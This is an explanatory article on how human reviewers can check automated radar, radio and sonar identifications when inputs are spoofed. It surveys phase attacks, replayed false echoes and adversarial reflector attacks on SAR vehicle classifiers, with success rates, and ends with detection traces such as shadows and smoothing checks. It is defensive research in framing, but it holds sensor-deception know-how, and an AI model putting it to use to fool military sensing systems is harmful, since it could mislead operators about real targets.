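# What human reviewers can verify when radar, radio or sonar inputs are spoofed

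## How radar, radio and sonar data reach a human reviewer

Radar, radio receivers and sonar measure microwaves, radio transmissions and underwater sound, most of which people cannot sense. Software now does much of the initial analysis, such as finding vehicles in radar images, identifying types of radio signal and estimating where ships and aircraft are. In many systems, a human reviewer must then confirm or reject what the software reports before anyone acts on it. The reviewer works from a rendering, which is a picture, plot, sound or symbol that a computer has made from the sensor data. An input is spoofed if an adversary has shaped the data so that the system reports something false. Whether the reviewer can catch the false report depends on what the rendering shows and how well the reviewer can read it.

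### The photograph case

The idea that a person can catch such an error owes much to research on photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r that would make a neural network f give a picture x the wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l. The altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals, but in one set of examples the network labelled them all ostriches. A small change to an input, chosen to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer, is called an adversarial perturbation.

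Szegedy and colleagues called these changes "imperceptible" and assumed they were too small to alter what a picture shows, so if people still see a bear and the classifier reports a truck, the people are right. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition based on this assumption for attacks that may recolour or restyle a picture instead of making small changes to its pixels. Under this definition, people's most common label must be the same for the altered picture as for the original, the classifier must give a different label, and people's average rating of how modified the picture looks must stay within a small tolerance.

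The matching labels matter more to a reviewer than the ratings, because someone who notices no tampering can still see that the bear is not a truck and overrule the machine. People don't notice tampering consistently. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on 346 participants and found that none produced images that passed as unmodified. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people were shown examples of what to look for, then each judged whether 50 bird photographs had perturbations. They did poorly on the weakest changes and caught the strongest more than 80% of the time.

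Human vision is also slightly susceptible to adversarial perturbations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Choices leaned a few percentage points towards the version perturbed towards "cat". When participants had unlimited time to say whether a strongly perturbed picture showed a cat or a dog, they were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbation was upside down. Even so, a person looking at a photograph is right in most cases where a classifier fails.

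### Data with no natural view

Researchers often extend the result about photographs to other kinds of input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and altered examples as identical pictures to the human eye, and adds in parentheses that the same holds for inputs more generally. This claim is hard to apply to radar or radio data, because there is nothing to look at until a computer has made a picture, and people don't grow up learning to recognize objects in radar images.

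"Imperceptible" therefore means something different for these sensors. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) deals with radar images of vehicles to which an attacker has attached reflecting objects. It calls the resulting changes imperceptible because such images "are not easy to interpret by human eyes". Someone viewing an imperceptibly altered photograph can still recognise the object, but someone viewing a radar image may not, and then has no answer of their own to compare with the machine's.

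Radio data resembles a photograph even less. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning on radio signals, describes perceptibility in this field as "machine defined, not human defined". It measures perceptibility by the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that a receiver decodes wrongly. A perturbation counts as perceptible if it garbles the message for the intended receiver, regardless of what a person might see on a plot.

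People can learn to read these renderings. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that builds imaging radars, has taught more than 500 military, government and civilian students to do so, according to *Overview of Synthetic Aperture Radar at Sandia National Laboratories* (Branch, 2016). The fuller course takes a week in the classroom and two weeks of practice. Image analysts also have a rating scale, Radar-NIIRS, which grades a radar image from 0 to 9 by what a person can make out in it. The open question is how well people with such training do at different tasks, such as finding a vehicle, confirming its type or noticing that someone has tampered with the data.

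### From radar echoes to a chip

A radar sends out microwave pulses and times the echoes. Resolving fine detail normally requires a long antenna. NASA's *What is SAR* gives the example of a satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5 cm, which would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve features 10 m across. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead combines echoes that a short antenna gathers along a flight path, as if one very long antenna had received them all.

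The radar records each echo's amplitude (the strength of the wave) and phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). Data that include both are called complex. A computer focuses the echoes into a complex image, then usually drops the phase for display and shows each pixel's strength as a shade of grey. In *SIS-AOP*, a Sandia presentation on automated vehicle detection, Erteza (2021) calls synthetic aperture radar (SAR) "a computed imaging technique" and warns that bushes, dirt mounds, buildings and rock edges can all look like vehicles in SAR images.

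The result resembles a black-and-white aerial photograph closely enough to mislead. NASA's *Image interpretation* puts part of the difficulty down to the sideways viewing geometry, which is unlike ordinary sight. Three effects account for much of the strangeness:

- Speckle is a grainy texture over fields and other rough surfaces. Each pixel adds up echoes from many small reflectors that the radar cannot separate, and these reinforce or cancel one another.
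- Radar shadow is a dark area behind a tall object or steep slope, where the beam does not reach.
- Layover displaces the top of a tall object towards the radar's flight path, because the top is closer to the radar than the base.

In Branch's explanation of layover, the beam may strike the ground, the side of a building and part of a phone tower at the same distance from the radar. If the three also line up in the image's other direction, they fall into a single pixel. A tree behind the building can appear on top of the building's shadow.

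Odd features also appear in radar images when no adversary is involved. Doerry and Bickel (2024), in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality*, reproduce an image in which a tank with one gun barrel appears to have three. The extra two came from echoes that had bounced off the ground once or twice on the way. Wind smears trees in a SAR image, and a moving vehicle can appear beside its true position. A reviewer who rejected every image with an impossible detail would reject some genuine images.

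Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds or names targets in sensor data. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Furukawa, 2018) describes the standard three stages for SAR. Detection picks out regions that might hold a target. Discrimination discards regions that do not look like targets and passes on the rest as chips, which are small images each cut out around one suspected target. Classification then labels each chip with a target type, such as T-72 tank. The paper notes that people struggle to recognise SAR targets because the images have no colour and a target's reflected shape changes. It also notes that a classifier's scores alone are hard for a person to verify.

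Most research uses image chips from one public collection, MSTAR. Each chip is 128 by 128 pixels and shows a military vehicle at a resolution of about one foot. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) points out that the backgrounds are so closely tied to the vehicles that software can score well even when the vehicle is missing from the scene. A reviewer who studies the vehicle's outline may therefore be checking evidence that the classifier did not use.

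### From radio samples to a spectrogram

A digital radio receiver stores the incoming wave as complex data, in a stream of paired numbers called I/Q samples. Each pair gives the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant. A long list of these pairs is hard for a person to interpret, so software turns it into a spectrogram, a plot of signal strength by frequency and time. The software cuts the stream into short stretches, calculates the signal strength at each frequency in each stretch, and lays the results side by side. Operators call the plot a waterfall plot when it scrolls as new data arrive.

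A spectrogram shows a reader roughly when a transmission began and ended, its frequency and its bandwidth. Automated systems often make finer distinctions, such as identifying the modulation (the scheme by which a transmitter puts its message onto the wave) or telling individual transmitters apart by manufacturing flaws, which Wong and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible even between units of the same model. They found that some signal detectors treat waterfall plots as ordinary images, while many classifiers take in the raw samples. When a classifier uses raw samples and the reviewer has a spectrogram, they are examining different forms of the signal.

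### Sonar pictures, plots and sound

Active sonar works like radar but uses sound instead of microwaves. It sends a pulse through the water and times the echoes. A side-scan sonar does this to the left and right of a moving vessel and stacks the returns as strips to form an image of the seabed. An object standing on the bottom appears as a bright patch with an acoustic shadow behind it, and divers, mine-hunters and wreck surveyors learn to interpret the patch and shadow together.

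Passive sonar only listens, usually with a row of underwater microphones. A computer can estimate a sound's direction by comparing when it reaches each microphone. The operator may see a plot of loudness by direction and time, or a spectrogram, where an engine's steady hum appears as a line. Many operators can also listen through headphones. Audio is the closest of all these renderings to a natural view, because people have long practice at recognising things by ear. But the computer has already isolated the sound from one direction and filtered out part of it, and may have shifted the pitch so that people can hear it.

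### From several sensors to one symbol

Operators in a ship's control room or an air defence centre rarely rely on a single sensor. A radar may detect an object at a certain distance and bearing, while a radio receiver picks up a transmission from the same direction and a transponder on the object broadcasts a name and position. Software first groups the reports that appear to belong to the same object, then combines them into one estimate, a step engineers call fusion.

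A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Each new sensor report updates the track, and between reports the software projects the object's position along its expected path. The screen shows the track as a symbol, often with a short line for course and speed and a shape or colour for friend, foe or unknown. Operators may be able to call up the reports behind the track, but the symbol looks much the same whether three sensors gave matching reports or one sensor supplied all the data.

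### Four ways to deceive the system

An intruder who gets into the computers or data links can alter data after the sensor has measured the scene correctly. Many experiments on SAR classifiers alter data at this stage, because changing pixels in a file is easy in a laboratory. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* describes such break-ins as hardly feasible in practice. That is a fair caution about the experiments, but feasibility depends on how well the owner protects the system.

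An adversary without that access can send false signals to the receiver, such as a transmission that imitates a radar echo. The receiver records whatever arrives at its antenna. Doerry and Bickel note that a false radar signal adds to the true echoes and does not replace them, although a clever adversary might make it look as if it had. The air and the receiver's electronics also distort the false signal. For small perturbations of radio signals, Wong and colleagues conclude that this distortion forces the attacker to use more power, which does more damage to the message that the radio signal carries.

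Physical decoys, such as a dummy vehicle or reflectors on a real one, need no transmitter. The Alaska Satellite Facility explains that the angular shapes of buildings and bridges reflect radar strongly and show up as bright spots, and a decoy can use the same effect. The sensor measures the decoy accurately, so the error lies in what the software or the reviewer infers from the image.

Doerry and Bickel distinguish noise jamming, which masks the radar's signal, from spoofing, which supplies information about things that are not there. Heavy jamming is usually obvious on the screen, but a reviewer may still be unable to tell what it hides. Weak noise is harder to spot because it has the same grainy look as open ground in a SAR image. Interference does not prove hostile intent. For example, one of Doerry and Bickel's images shows a group of vehicles behind a pattern that came from an ordinary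 wireless data service.

### A review system at Lincoln Laboratory

*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes Lincoln Laboratory's work on a US defence project for processing SAR images. At the time, seven image analysts and a supervisor needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report. Planners expected new drones to collect far more data, with one aircraft imaging up to 140,000 square kilometres a day. The project aimed for two analysts and a supervisor to finish a report within five minutes of receiving the data.

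The software's detector marked bright objects and cut out a small image, or chip, around each one. Further steps scored how much each object resembled a target. The software then sharpened the remaining chips and passed them to a classifier, which compared each with stored templates. Each template was an average radar image of one vehicle type from one angle, with 72 templates per type. The analyst received the classifier's answer and confidence, the sharpened chip and the best-matching templates, and then had to determine the true target type.

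This gave the analyst more information than a label alone, but all of it came from the same radar data, so it could still mislead. In one test, the classifier had no templates for the HMMWV, a light military truck, and should have returned "unknown". Instead, it labelled the truck an M113 armoured personnel carrier in 71 of 194 images. An analyst checking one of those labels would have seen a blurred vehicle next to the M113 template that best resembled it.

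The software also determined where the analyst looked. In a test on 30 square kilometres of terrain, the detector marked 905 objects that were not targets, and the later stages removed all but three. At that setting the system found about 80% of the real targets, and the rest produced no cue. An adversary can exploit this by making a target look like background, because a reviewer who works from cues then has no image chip to examine. These figures are for the algorithms alone, tested on undisguised vehicles.

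The only way analysts could get beyond the data they had was to send the radar back for another pass at a resolution of 0.3 m, finer than the 1 m of the wide search. A second pass would expose an image chip that someone had altered in storage, unless the intruder altered the new one too. It would be less effective against a decoy, which would still be in the field when the aircraft returned, although the sharper image might reveal it.

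## What a display leaves out of the sensor data

Most displays leave out part of the sensor data. If two sets of data produce the same picture, no reviewer, however well trained, can tell from the picture which set the sensor recorded. A reviewer's chance of catching a spoofed input therefore depends partly on whether the adversary's change appears on the display.

### Many inputs, one picture

Each pixel in a complex SAR image is a pair of numbers. The pixel's amplitude is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the pairs (300, 400) and (500, 0) both have an amplitude of 500 and differ only in phase. A screen that shows only amplitude gives both pixels the same shade of grey. More generally, when different data produce the same picture, a reviewer cannot tell from the picture which data produced it.

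Information theory has a more general result, the data processing inequality. Suppose a reviewer wants to know y, the type of vehicle in a scene. The sensor data are x, and a computer makes the picture z from x alone. The inequality is

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In plain words, a computer cannot add information about the vehicle by processing the data. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a matching result for classifiers that choose between two classes. The best possible classifier is at least as likely to make a mistake on processed data as on the original data.

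A rendering can still help a person more than raw samples, because it shows information that nobody could read in the samples. Turgeman and Tirer show a similar effect in a simplified model, where a classifier trained on a limited number of examples makes fewer errors after suitable processing. The limit applies only to pictures made from the sensor data alone. Software that adds a map or a photograph brings in information from elsewhere.

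The discarded part may not matter for a given task. In *Magnitude Is All You Need?*, Gunasekar and Rangarajan (2026) tested classifiers that combined ordinary neural network layers with quantum circuits. Using amplitude alone, their best model identified three types of vehicle in the MSTAR collection with 99.57% accuracy, and adding phase brought little or no improvement. In models without the ordinary layers, phase raised accuracy by up to 21.65 percentage points. But these images were genuine, and an adversary can alter the part of the data that the display drops.

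### A worked example with a SAR image

Suppose software prepares a complex SAR image for an ordinary screen. It drops the phase, keeps a 60 dB range of amplitudes and divides that range evenly into 256 shades of grey. Decibels (dB) measure ratios: each 20 dB is a factor of 10 in amplitude, so 60 dB is a factor of 1,000. One shade then covers

60 dB ÷ 256 ≈ 0.23 dB

and since 10^(0.23/20) ≈ 1.027, the brightest and faintest amplitudes within one shade differ by about 2.7%. An adversary who raised a pixel's amplitude by 1% would usually leave its shade unchanged.

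The software has to compress the data to display it. Doerry (2019), in *SAR Image Scaling, Dynamic Range, Radiometric Calibration, and Display*, gives the example of a radar with 0.1 m resolution that needs a range of 115 dB to cover everything from its own noise to a very bright reflector. By commonly quoted estimates, people can perceive only 30 to 40 dB in a single picture. A typical screen accepts 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels.

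Changes of more than one shade may also escape notice. Doerry cites an estimate that a picture needs about 100 grey levels to look smoothly shaded. If 100 levels covered the same 60 dB, each step would be 0.6 dB, or about 7% in amplitude. Speckle can hide much larger changes in a single pixel. Over uniform ground, speckle gives amplitudes a Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is about 52% of its mean, so neighbouring pixels differ widely even in untampered data.

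Dropping the phase removes far more. SICD, a standard file format for complex SAR images, can store each pixel's amplitude in 8 bits and its phase in another 8. A 128-by-128 chip has 16,384 pixels, and each could take any of 256 phase values without changing the picture. The number of different files that would display as exactly the same chip has more than 39,000 digits. Many of them could not come from a working radar, but the reviewer cannot rule them out from the picture.

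A second picture showing the phase would not help much. In a single SAR image, phase values spread almost evenly over all angles, as Doerry shows with a histogram. *SAR Processing Overview*, a guide from the radar satellite operator ICEYE, notes that phase data may look like random noise and that interpreting them directly is not useful for people. Phase becomes readable when software compares two images taken from nearly the same position at different times. This method, coherent change detection, typically shows undisturbed ground as white and disturbed ground as dark.

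The choice of grey scale also affects what a reviewer can see. Doerry applies several scales to one radar image of a Sandia test site. The image's stored amplitudes run from 0 to 65,535, with a median of 58. One of them, a linear scale, shows every amplitude above 464 as white, so a white pixel may represent an echo 100 times as strong as the white pixel next to it. A logarithmic scale keeps the full range, but each shade covers about 0.38 dB, or 4.4% in amplitude, and the picture may look washed out.

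Many amplitude images are also averages. According to ICEYE, software typically divides the radar's flight path into 2 to 12 sections, makes an image from each and combines them. This reduces speckle but can dim a glint that was bright from only a few angles.

### A worked example with a spectrogram

A receiver might record a million complex samples per second. Software might then calculate the signal strength at each frequency over stretches of 1,000 samples, or one millisecond, and average 20 stretches to make each line of a spectrogram. Many digital transmitters encode their messages in changes of phase. If a transmitter sends 100,000 symbols per second, each line of the spectrogram covers 2,000 symbols, and a reader cannot recover their order. Two transmissions with different messages look almost the same if their frequency, bandwidth and strength match.

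Short signals also look faint on the display. Each line covers 20 milliseconds, so a pulse that lasts a tenth of a millisecond adds only 1/200 of the energy that a continuous signal of the same strength would.

How much information a spectrogram loses depends on its settings. If the software uses overlapping stretches of signal and does not average them, a program can often reconstruct much of the phase from the signal strengths, but a person cannot do this by looking at the plot.

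### When the classifier reads the reviewer's picture

A detail missing from the display could have caused a wrong label only if the classifier received it. In the simplest arrangement, the classifier and the reviewer receive the same picture. The label is then f(r(x)), where r converts the sensor data x into the picture and f is the classifier. Any two inputs that produce the same picture get the same label, so discarded phase cannot have caused the error. The cause must be in the pixel values on the screen, although it may be too faint for a person to notice.

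This arrangement is common in research. *CVGG-Net* (2023), which proposes a ship classifier, notes that most deep learning work on SAR relies on amplitude. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues trained eight neural networks on MSTAR chips converted to 8-bit JPEGs.

Li and colleagues then measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground each contributed to a network's score. They replaced these regions with faint noise in every combination and averaged the effect on the score to get each region's Shapley value. The ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total, although it holds no real evidence about the type of vehicle. In the network that relied most on the ground, the vehicle contributed only 27%. If an adversary fooled such a network by altering the ground, the vehicle would still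 look right to a reviewer, who could therefore reject the label.

The argument about phase holds only if the reviewer sees exactly the same image that the classifier received. Viewing software may resize an image chip or adjust its contrast, and the reviewer then sees a slightly different image.

### When the classifier reads richer data

Other classifiers work on complex-valued data. *EMWaveNet* (2024) describes a system whose detector and classifier both read complex SAR images, because most existing networks cannot use the phase. Sandia's vehicle-detection software also starts from a complex image in SICD format, according to Erteza. Radio classifiers that read raw samples have the same mismatch between their input and the reviewer's display.

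An adversary can change the label a classifier gives to radar data without changing the amplitude picture a reviewer sees. *Perturbing the Phase* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) defines a phase attack as a change to the data in which every pixel keeps its amplitude. Edits of this kind to stored radar data reduced some classifiers' scores to zero. Eilers and colleagues add that people would struggle to spot the change even on a display of the phase, because phase is normally so noisy.

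A phase attack doesn't change the amplitude, so the picture is as reliable as it was before. If the picture clearly shows a truck and the classifier labels it a tank, the reviewer can reject the label without knowing anything about the phase. The reviewer can't do this when the classifier relies on details the display doesn't show, such as a transmitter's manufacturing flaws, because they have no judgment of their own to compare with the label.

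### When the reviewer's view comes from the classifier

Some reviewers see only a program's conclusions. The Sandia software that Erteza describes produces a file of labels and locations, which users can read directly or load into other tools. A symbol for a hostile aircraft on an air defence screen is also a conclusion. If the system has misidentified the aircraft, the symbol will be wrong too, and comparing it with the label won't reveal the error. By the data processing inequality, a view made from the label alone holds no more information about the aircraft than the label does. Using several sensors to produce the symbol may not help if one deception affected them all.

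Computer-generated pictures can repeat an error less obviously. Researchers have built software that converts SAR images into something like colour photographs, which people find easier to read. *GeoNLI* (2026), a system that interprets satellite images in ordinary language, includes such a converter. But *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes another converter, calls the task "fundamentally ill-posed". *SAR-TopoGuard* (Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different photographs could match a single SAR image. The software has to supply the missing detail, and it may invent field patterns or strokes that look like roads.

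Sarkar and colleagues compared converted images with real satellite photographs of the same places. Only about 27% of the edges in images made with the Pix2Pix converter matched edges in the photographs. They describe the converters they tested as low-fidelity, and each pixel covered 10 m of ground, too coarse to show a vehicle's shape. The figure is therefore a reason to suspect invented detail in converted images, but it doesn't measure how often vehicles would be misidentified.

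The *OSCAR* converter uses a network to describe a radar image in a text prompt, which then guides the program that draws the picture. If the network misreads the scene, the new picture may look like independent support for the mistake. Sarkar and colleagues propose a partial safeguard that removes fine detail wherever the radar image shows no edges. It raised the share of matching edges by less than 0.2 percentage points. It also tests the picture only against the radar data, so a false object that produced sharp edges in those data would pass.

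### Three questions for the reviewer

To confirm an automated identification, someone has to answer three separate questions:

1. Does the label fit the rendering?
2. Does the rendering fit the data?
3. Do the data fit the world?

A reviewer with enough skill can compare the label with the rendering by eye. *SARLANG-1M* (2025), which presents a collection of SAR images for training and testing AI models, notes that labelling such images takes expert knowledge.

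A reviewer may not have access to the sensor data needed to check the rendering. ICEYE's *Types of SAR Data Products* notes that processors usually discard the phase after forming an image. Capella Space, another satellite radar company, lists in its *Data Formats Summary* one product with both amplitude and phase and a derived product with amplitude only.

A reviewer who has the complex file can remake the picture with different settings. *Remap methods*, the documentation for the SAR software library sarpy, describes a logarithmic grey scale with adjustable range and contrast. Changing the scale can separate echoes that all appeared white in the original picture. If a picture remade with the original settings differs from the original, someone may have altered the original after the software made it.

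Neither comparison shows whether the data match the real world. A file can have a valid digital signature, showing that nobody has changed it since the receiver signed it, even if the incoming wave was not an echo from a real vehicle. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) makes the same point about power grids and water networks, where authentication and similar security methods do not test whether the measurements make sense for the physical process.

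Suppose an adversary transmits a signal that imitates the echo from a tank. The receiver records the signal accurately, software correctly computes a picture with a tank-like shape in it, and the classifier reports a tank. The label, the picture and the data are all consistent with each other, even though no tank is there.

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) describes digital radio frequency memory, a technology from the 1990s that produces false echoes by storing a radar's pulse and replaying it almost perfectly. In the paper's mathematical model, the radar receives noise plus a sum of copies of its own pulse, each with its own strength, delay, frequency shift and phase. Real and false echoes have the same mathematical form, so that form can't be used to tell them apart. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation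 and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) likewise describes the replayed signal as basically the same as one from a real target.

Pasqualetti and colleagues give an exact condition under which no check of the data can succeed. They write y(x, u, t) for the measurements at time t from a system that began in state x and came under attack u. The attack is undetectable if and only if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t)

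at all times for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂. In other words, there must be some normal situation, with no attack, that would have produced the same measurements. Their proof covers linear systems and assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system. The reasoning carries over to radar: if a real tank would have produced exactly the same samples, no picture made from those samples can expose the false one. A sensor, like a display, can turn different situations into the same output.

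### Traces of a false signal

An exact match is hard to achieve in practice. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor that tracks a system over time can catch attacks that a monitor checking each moment separately will miss. To evade the first kind of monitor, the attacker must keep the false measurements consistent with the system's behaviour at every instant.

An adversary faces a similar constraint with SAR, which combines many pulses from along the flight path. If a false echo's phase does not stay in step from pulse to pulse, the false target smears instead of forming a sharp image. Calatrava and colleagues consider SAR inherently hard to deceive for this reason, although they cite several studies that demonstrated ways to do it.

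A reviewer can check by eye whether a bright object in a radar image has a shadow. A false transmission adds to the real echoes, so it can create a bright shape but cannot easily darken the ground behind it. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a radar shadow of length h / tan ψ, where ψ is the angle between the beam and the ground. At an angle of 30 degrees, a vehicle 2 m high casts a shadow about 3.5 m long, which covers 11 or 12 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 m but only three or four at 1 m.

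An ordinary display can preserve this evidence. The radar's noise sets the brightness of a deep shadow, and in Doerry's desert image the ground is typically about 13 dB brighter than that noise. On the 60 dB scale in the worked example, the shadow would be about 55 shades darker than the ground. In all eight networks that Li and colleagues tested, shadows contributed less than either the vehicle or the ground, so the reviewer may also give the shadow more weight than the classifier did.

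A missing shadow does not prove deception. Doerry suggests that the ground should be at least 10 dB brighter than the noise for shadows to be useful, and smooth surfaces such as tarmac or calm water may reflect too little to meet that threshold. A visible shadow does not rule out deception either, because a physical decoy casts a real one.

Some evidence appears only when the radar views an object from several angles. ICEYE describes splitting a long exposure into six or seven images, each from a different part of the flight path. Flat metal surfaces on a real vehicle may flash in one image and fade in the next, while a crude false target might stay equally bright in all of them. The ordinary picture blends these views, so the reviewer would have to ask for the separate images. ICEYE says the technique works best with exposures of at least ten seconds.

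Other traces never reach the picture, and software has to look for them in the signal. Calatrava and colleagues review several methods:

- A radar can vary its pulses unpredictably, so that a jammer replaying an earlier pulse sends the wrong one.
- The copying equipment can leave small errors in the phase, which a receiver can measure.
- Receivers in different places can compare their measurements of the same target.
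- A radar can measure polarisation, the direction in which the wave oscillates, and test whether it fits a real echo.

These methods become less reliable when the real echo is weak compared with the false signal, and many depend on someone choosing a suitable threshold. They also give the reviewer another automated result to trust, but add nothing new to the image. In radio, software can test whether a suspect signal decodes into a valid message, which a spectrogram does not show.

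## Experiments that fool SAR classifiers

Researchers have attacked SAR classifiers at three levels of realism. Some experiments change pixels in a stored image. Others add only patterns that a reflecting object could produce, and the most elaborate simulate the whole scene, from the vehicle's surface to the finished image. Most experiments use image chips from the MSTAR collection, each with a vehicle near the middle, and the attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel the vehicle. The success rate is the share of chips mislabelled after the attack, usually counted among those the classifier had labelled correctly before.

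### Pixel changes to stored images

Around 2020, researchers began applying attack methods designed for photographs to SAR chips. In these experiments, the attacker can edit the image file and usually knows everything about the classifier, including its internal weights. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods on 1,000 MSTAR chips, 100 for each of ten vehicle types. Eight neural networks had labelled all of these chips correctly. Two of the methods, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest change that will switch the label. On average, DeepFool fooled the networks 96.1% of the time and Carlini-Wagner 99.8%.

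Such small changes were fragile. Peng and colleagues added noise to the altered chips, or smoothed them with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value from its neighbourhood. They then ran the classifiers again. The table gives the share of chips that the classifiers still mislabelled, averaged over the eight networks. It includes a speckle-variant attack, which makes larger pixel changes, and an attack that adds simulated reflectors to the scene.

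| Attack | No further processing | Added noise | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 96.1% | 30.5% | 4.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 19.3% | 1.1% |
| Speckle-variant attack | 80.0% | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| One simulated reflector | 53.7% | 53.7% | 40.1% |
| Three simulated reflectors | 87.2% | 86.8% | 62.7% |

A reviewer who can rerun the classifier could lightly smooth the chip and check whether the label changes. If it changes from "tank" to "truck", the original label probably depended on very fine detail. But the larger alterations to the images mostly survived smoothing, so a stable label is weak evidence that nobody has altered the file. Smoothing may also change the labels of some genuine chips, and a reviewer would need to know how often before relying on the test.

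The attacker in these experiments knows the classifier, but the owner of a military system would keep it secret. An outsider can instead train a stand-in classifier, find changes that fool it, and hope the same changes fool the real one. Many studies made this easier for the attacker by training both classifiers on the same images.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well an attacker with only computer-generated images could fool SAR classifiers, in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*. They used the SAMPLE collection, which pairs 1,345 measured chips of ten vehicle types with synthetic versions of the same views. They trained eleven target networks on the measured chips, then attacked them with image changes designed on a stand-in network. With projected gradient descent, a standard attack method, the attack succeeded 51.87% of the time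 when the stand-in was trained on measured chips and 24.97% when it was trained on synthetic ones. Across six attack methods, using synthetic chips cut the success rate by 41% to 52% of its original value.

One likely reason is that the synthetic chips were imperfect copies. The stand-in correctly labelled more than 99.9% of them but only 66.47% of the measured chips. Peng and colleagues then adjusted the stand-in, without using any measured chips, so that its weaknesses would carry over better to measured data. This raised the success rate to 47.36%, recovering about five-sixths of the loss. Random noise fooled the target networks only about 0.1% of the time.

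Secrecy therefore gave less protection than the initial drop suggests. But the experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because it altered the stored measured chips directly. The collection was also so small that the target networks were trained on all of it, so the attack was tested only on images those networks had already seen.

### Changes that a radar could record

Many pixel changes have no physical counterpart. A real reflector doesn't brighten one isolated pixel. Its echo forms a bright spot or streak, often with fainter marks around it that come from the imaging process. In their 2022 paper, Peng and colleagues limited the attacker to patterns of this kind. They used a standard model in which the total echo is approximately the sum of the echoes from separate reflectors:

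E(f, φ) = E₁(f, φ) + E₂(f, φ) + … + E_N(f, φ)

Here f is the radar frequency, φ is the viewing angle and N is the number of reflectors. Each term in the sum describes a simple shape, such as a corner, a cylinder or an edge, with its own strength, position and size. Software converted the sum into an image and added it to a stored MSTAR chip.

On the same 1,000 chips, an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier fooled it 53.7% of the time with one simulated reflector, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. In one example, a classifier labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.43% confidence, so a reviewer can't rely on a high score to show that the label is correct. Attacks succeeded much less often without knowledge of the target classifier. Three reflectors designed against one network fooled the others 25.7% of the time on average.

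Some of these reflectors lay in the vehicle's radar shadow, where little of the beam arrives. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, objected that a real object there would return almost no signal. They required every simulated reflector to be on the vehicle, where it would also move with the vehicle. They tested their method on 100 MSTAR chips against nine classifiers, again with full knowledge of each classifier and a fixed radar direction. It succeeded more often than the earlier method when they discarded any reflectors outside the vehicle.

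The restriction also removes a clue for reviewers. A bright spot deep inside a shadow on flat ground would give them reason to suspect the file, because it is hard to explain with a low object in the scene. A bright spot on a vehicle is less suspicious because it could be a hatch, a storage box or the angle between two metal plates.

The 2023 paper shows its success rates only in a chart, but a follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, gives figures for three classifiers. Before the attack, the classifiers labelled 97% to 98% of chips correctly. One reflector on the vehicle cut that share to between 38% and 48%, and three cut it to between 8% and 17%.

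These simulations simplify how echoes combine by adding the brightness of the reflector's image to that of the vehicle's image, pixel by pixel. Real echoes add as waves, so the result depends on their phases. If the vehicle's echo has an amplitude of 3 in a pixel and the reflector's echo has an amplitude of 4, the combined amplitude can be anywhere from 1 to 7, but adding the images always gives 7. The error is greatest where both echoes are strong, which is likely when the reflector is on the vehicle.

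### Simulated scenes

In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) moved the attack back to the vehicle itself. They used three-dimensional computer models of vehicles and RaySAR, a program that traces simulated radar beams as they bounce off surfaces and computes the resulting image. Without adding any objects, they changed how strongly each small patch of the vehicle's surface reflected the beam, so that the vehicle stood out less from the ground. The attacker had to run the classifier repeatedly and see how its scores changed, but did not need its internal weights.

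The classifiers were trained and tested on simulated images, and they labelled every test image correctly before the attack. Under attack, accuracy differed sharply between vehicles. With 36 views of each, one network's accuracy fell to 0% for the BRDM-2 scout car, 2.8% for the 2S1 howitzer and 16.7% for the T-72 tank, but stayed at 80.6% for the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and 100% for the BTR-60 personnel carrier. Results also varied by network. Across ten networks, the attack's success rate on the T-72 ranged from 17% to 100%. An average over all vehicles and networks would not show that the attack failed completely in some cases.

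Unlike altering a photograph, this attack also makes the vehicle fainter against the ground, which removes some of the evidence a person would use to recognise it. A reviewer might notice that the vehicle looks dim but be less able to identify it, in which case the attack would weaken both the human check and the classifier.

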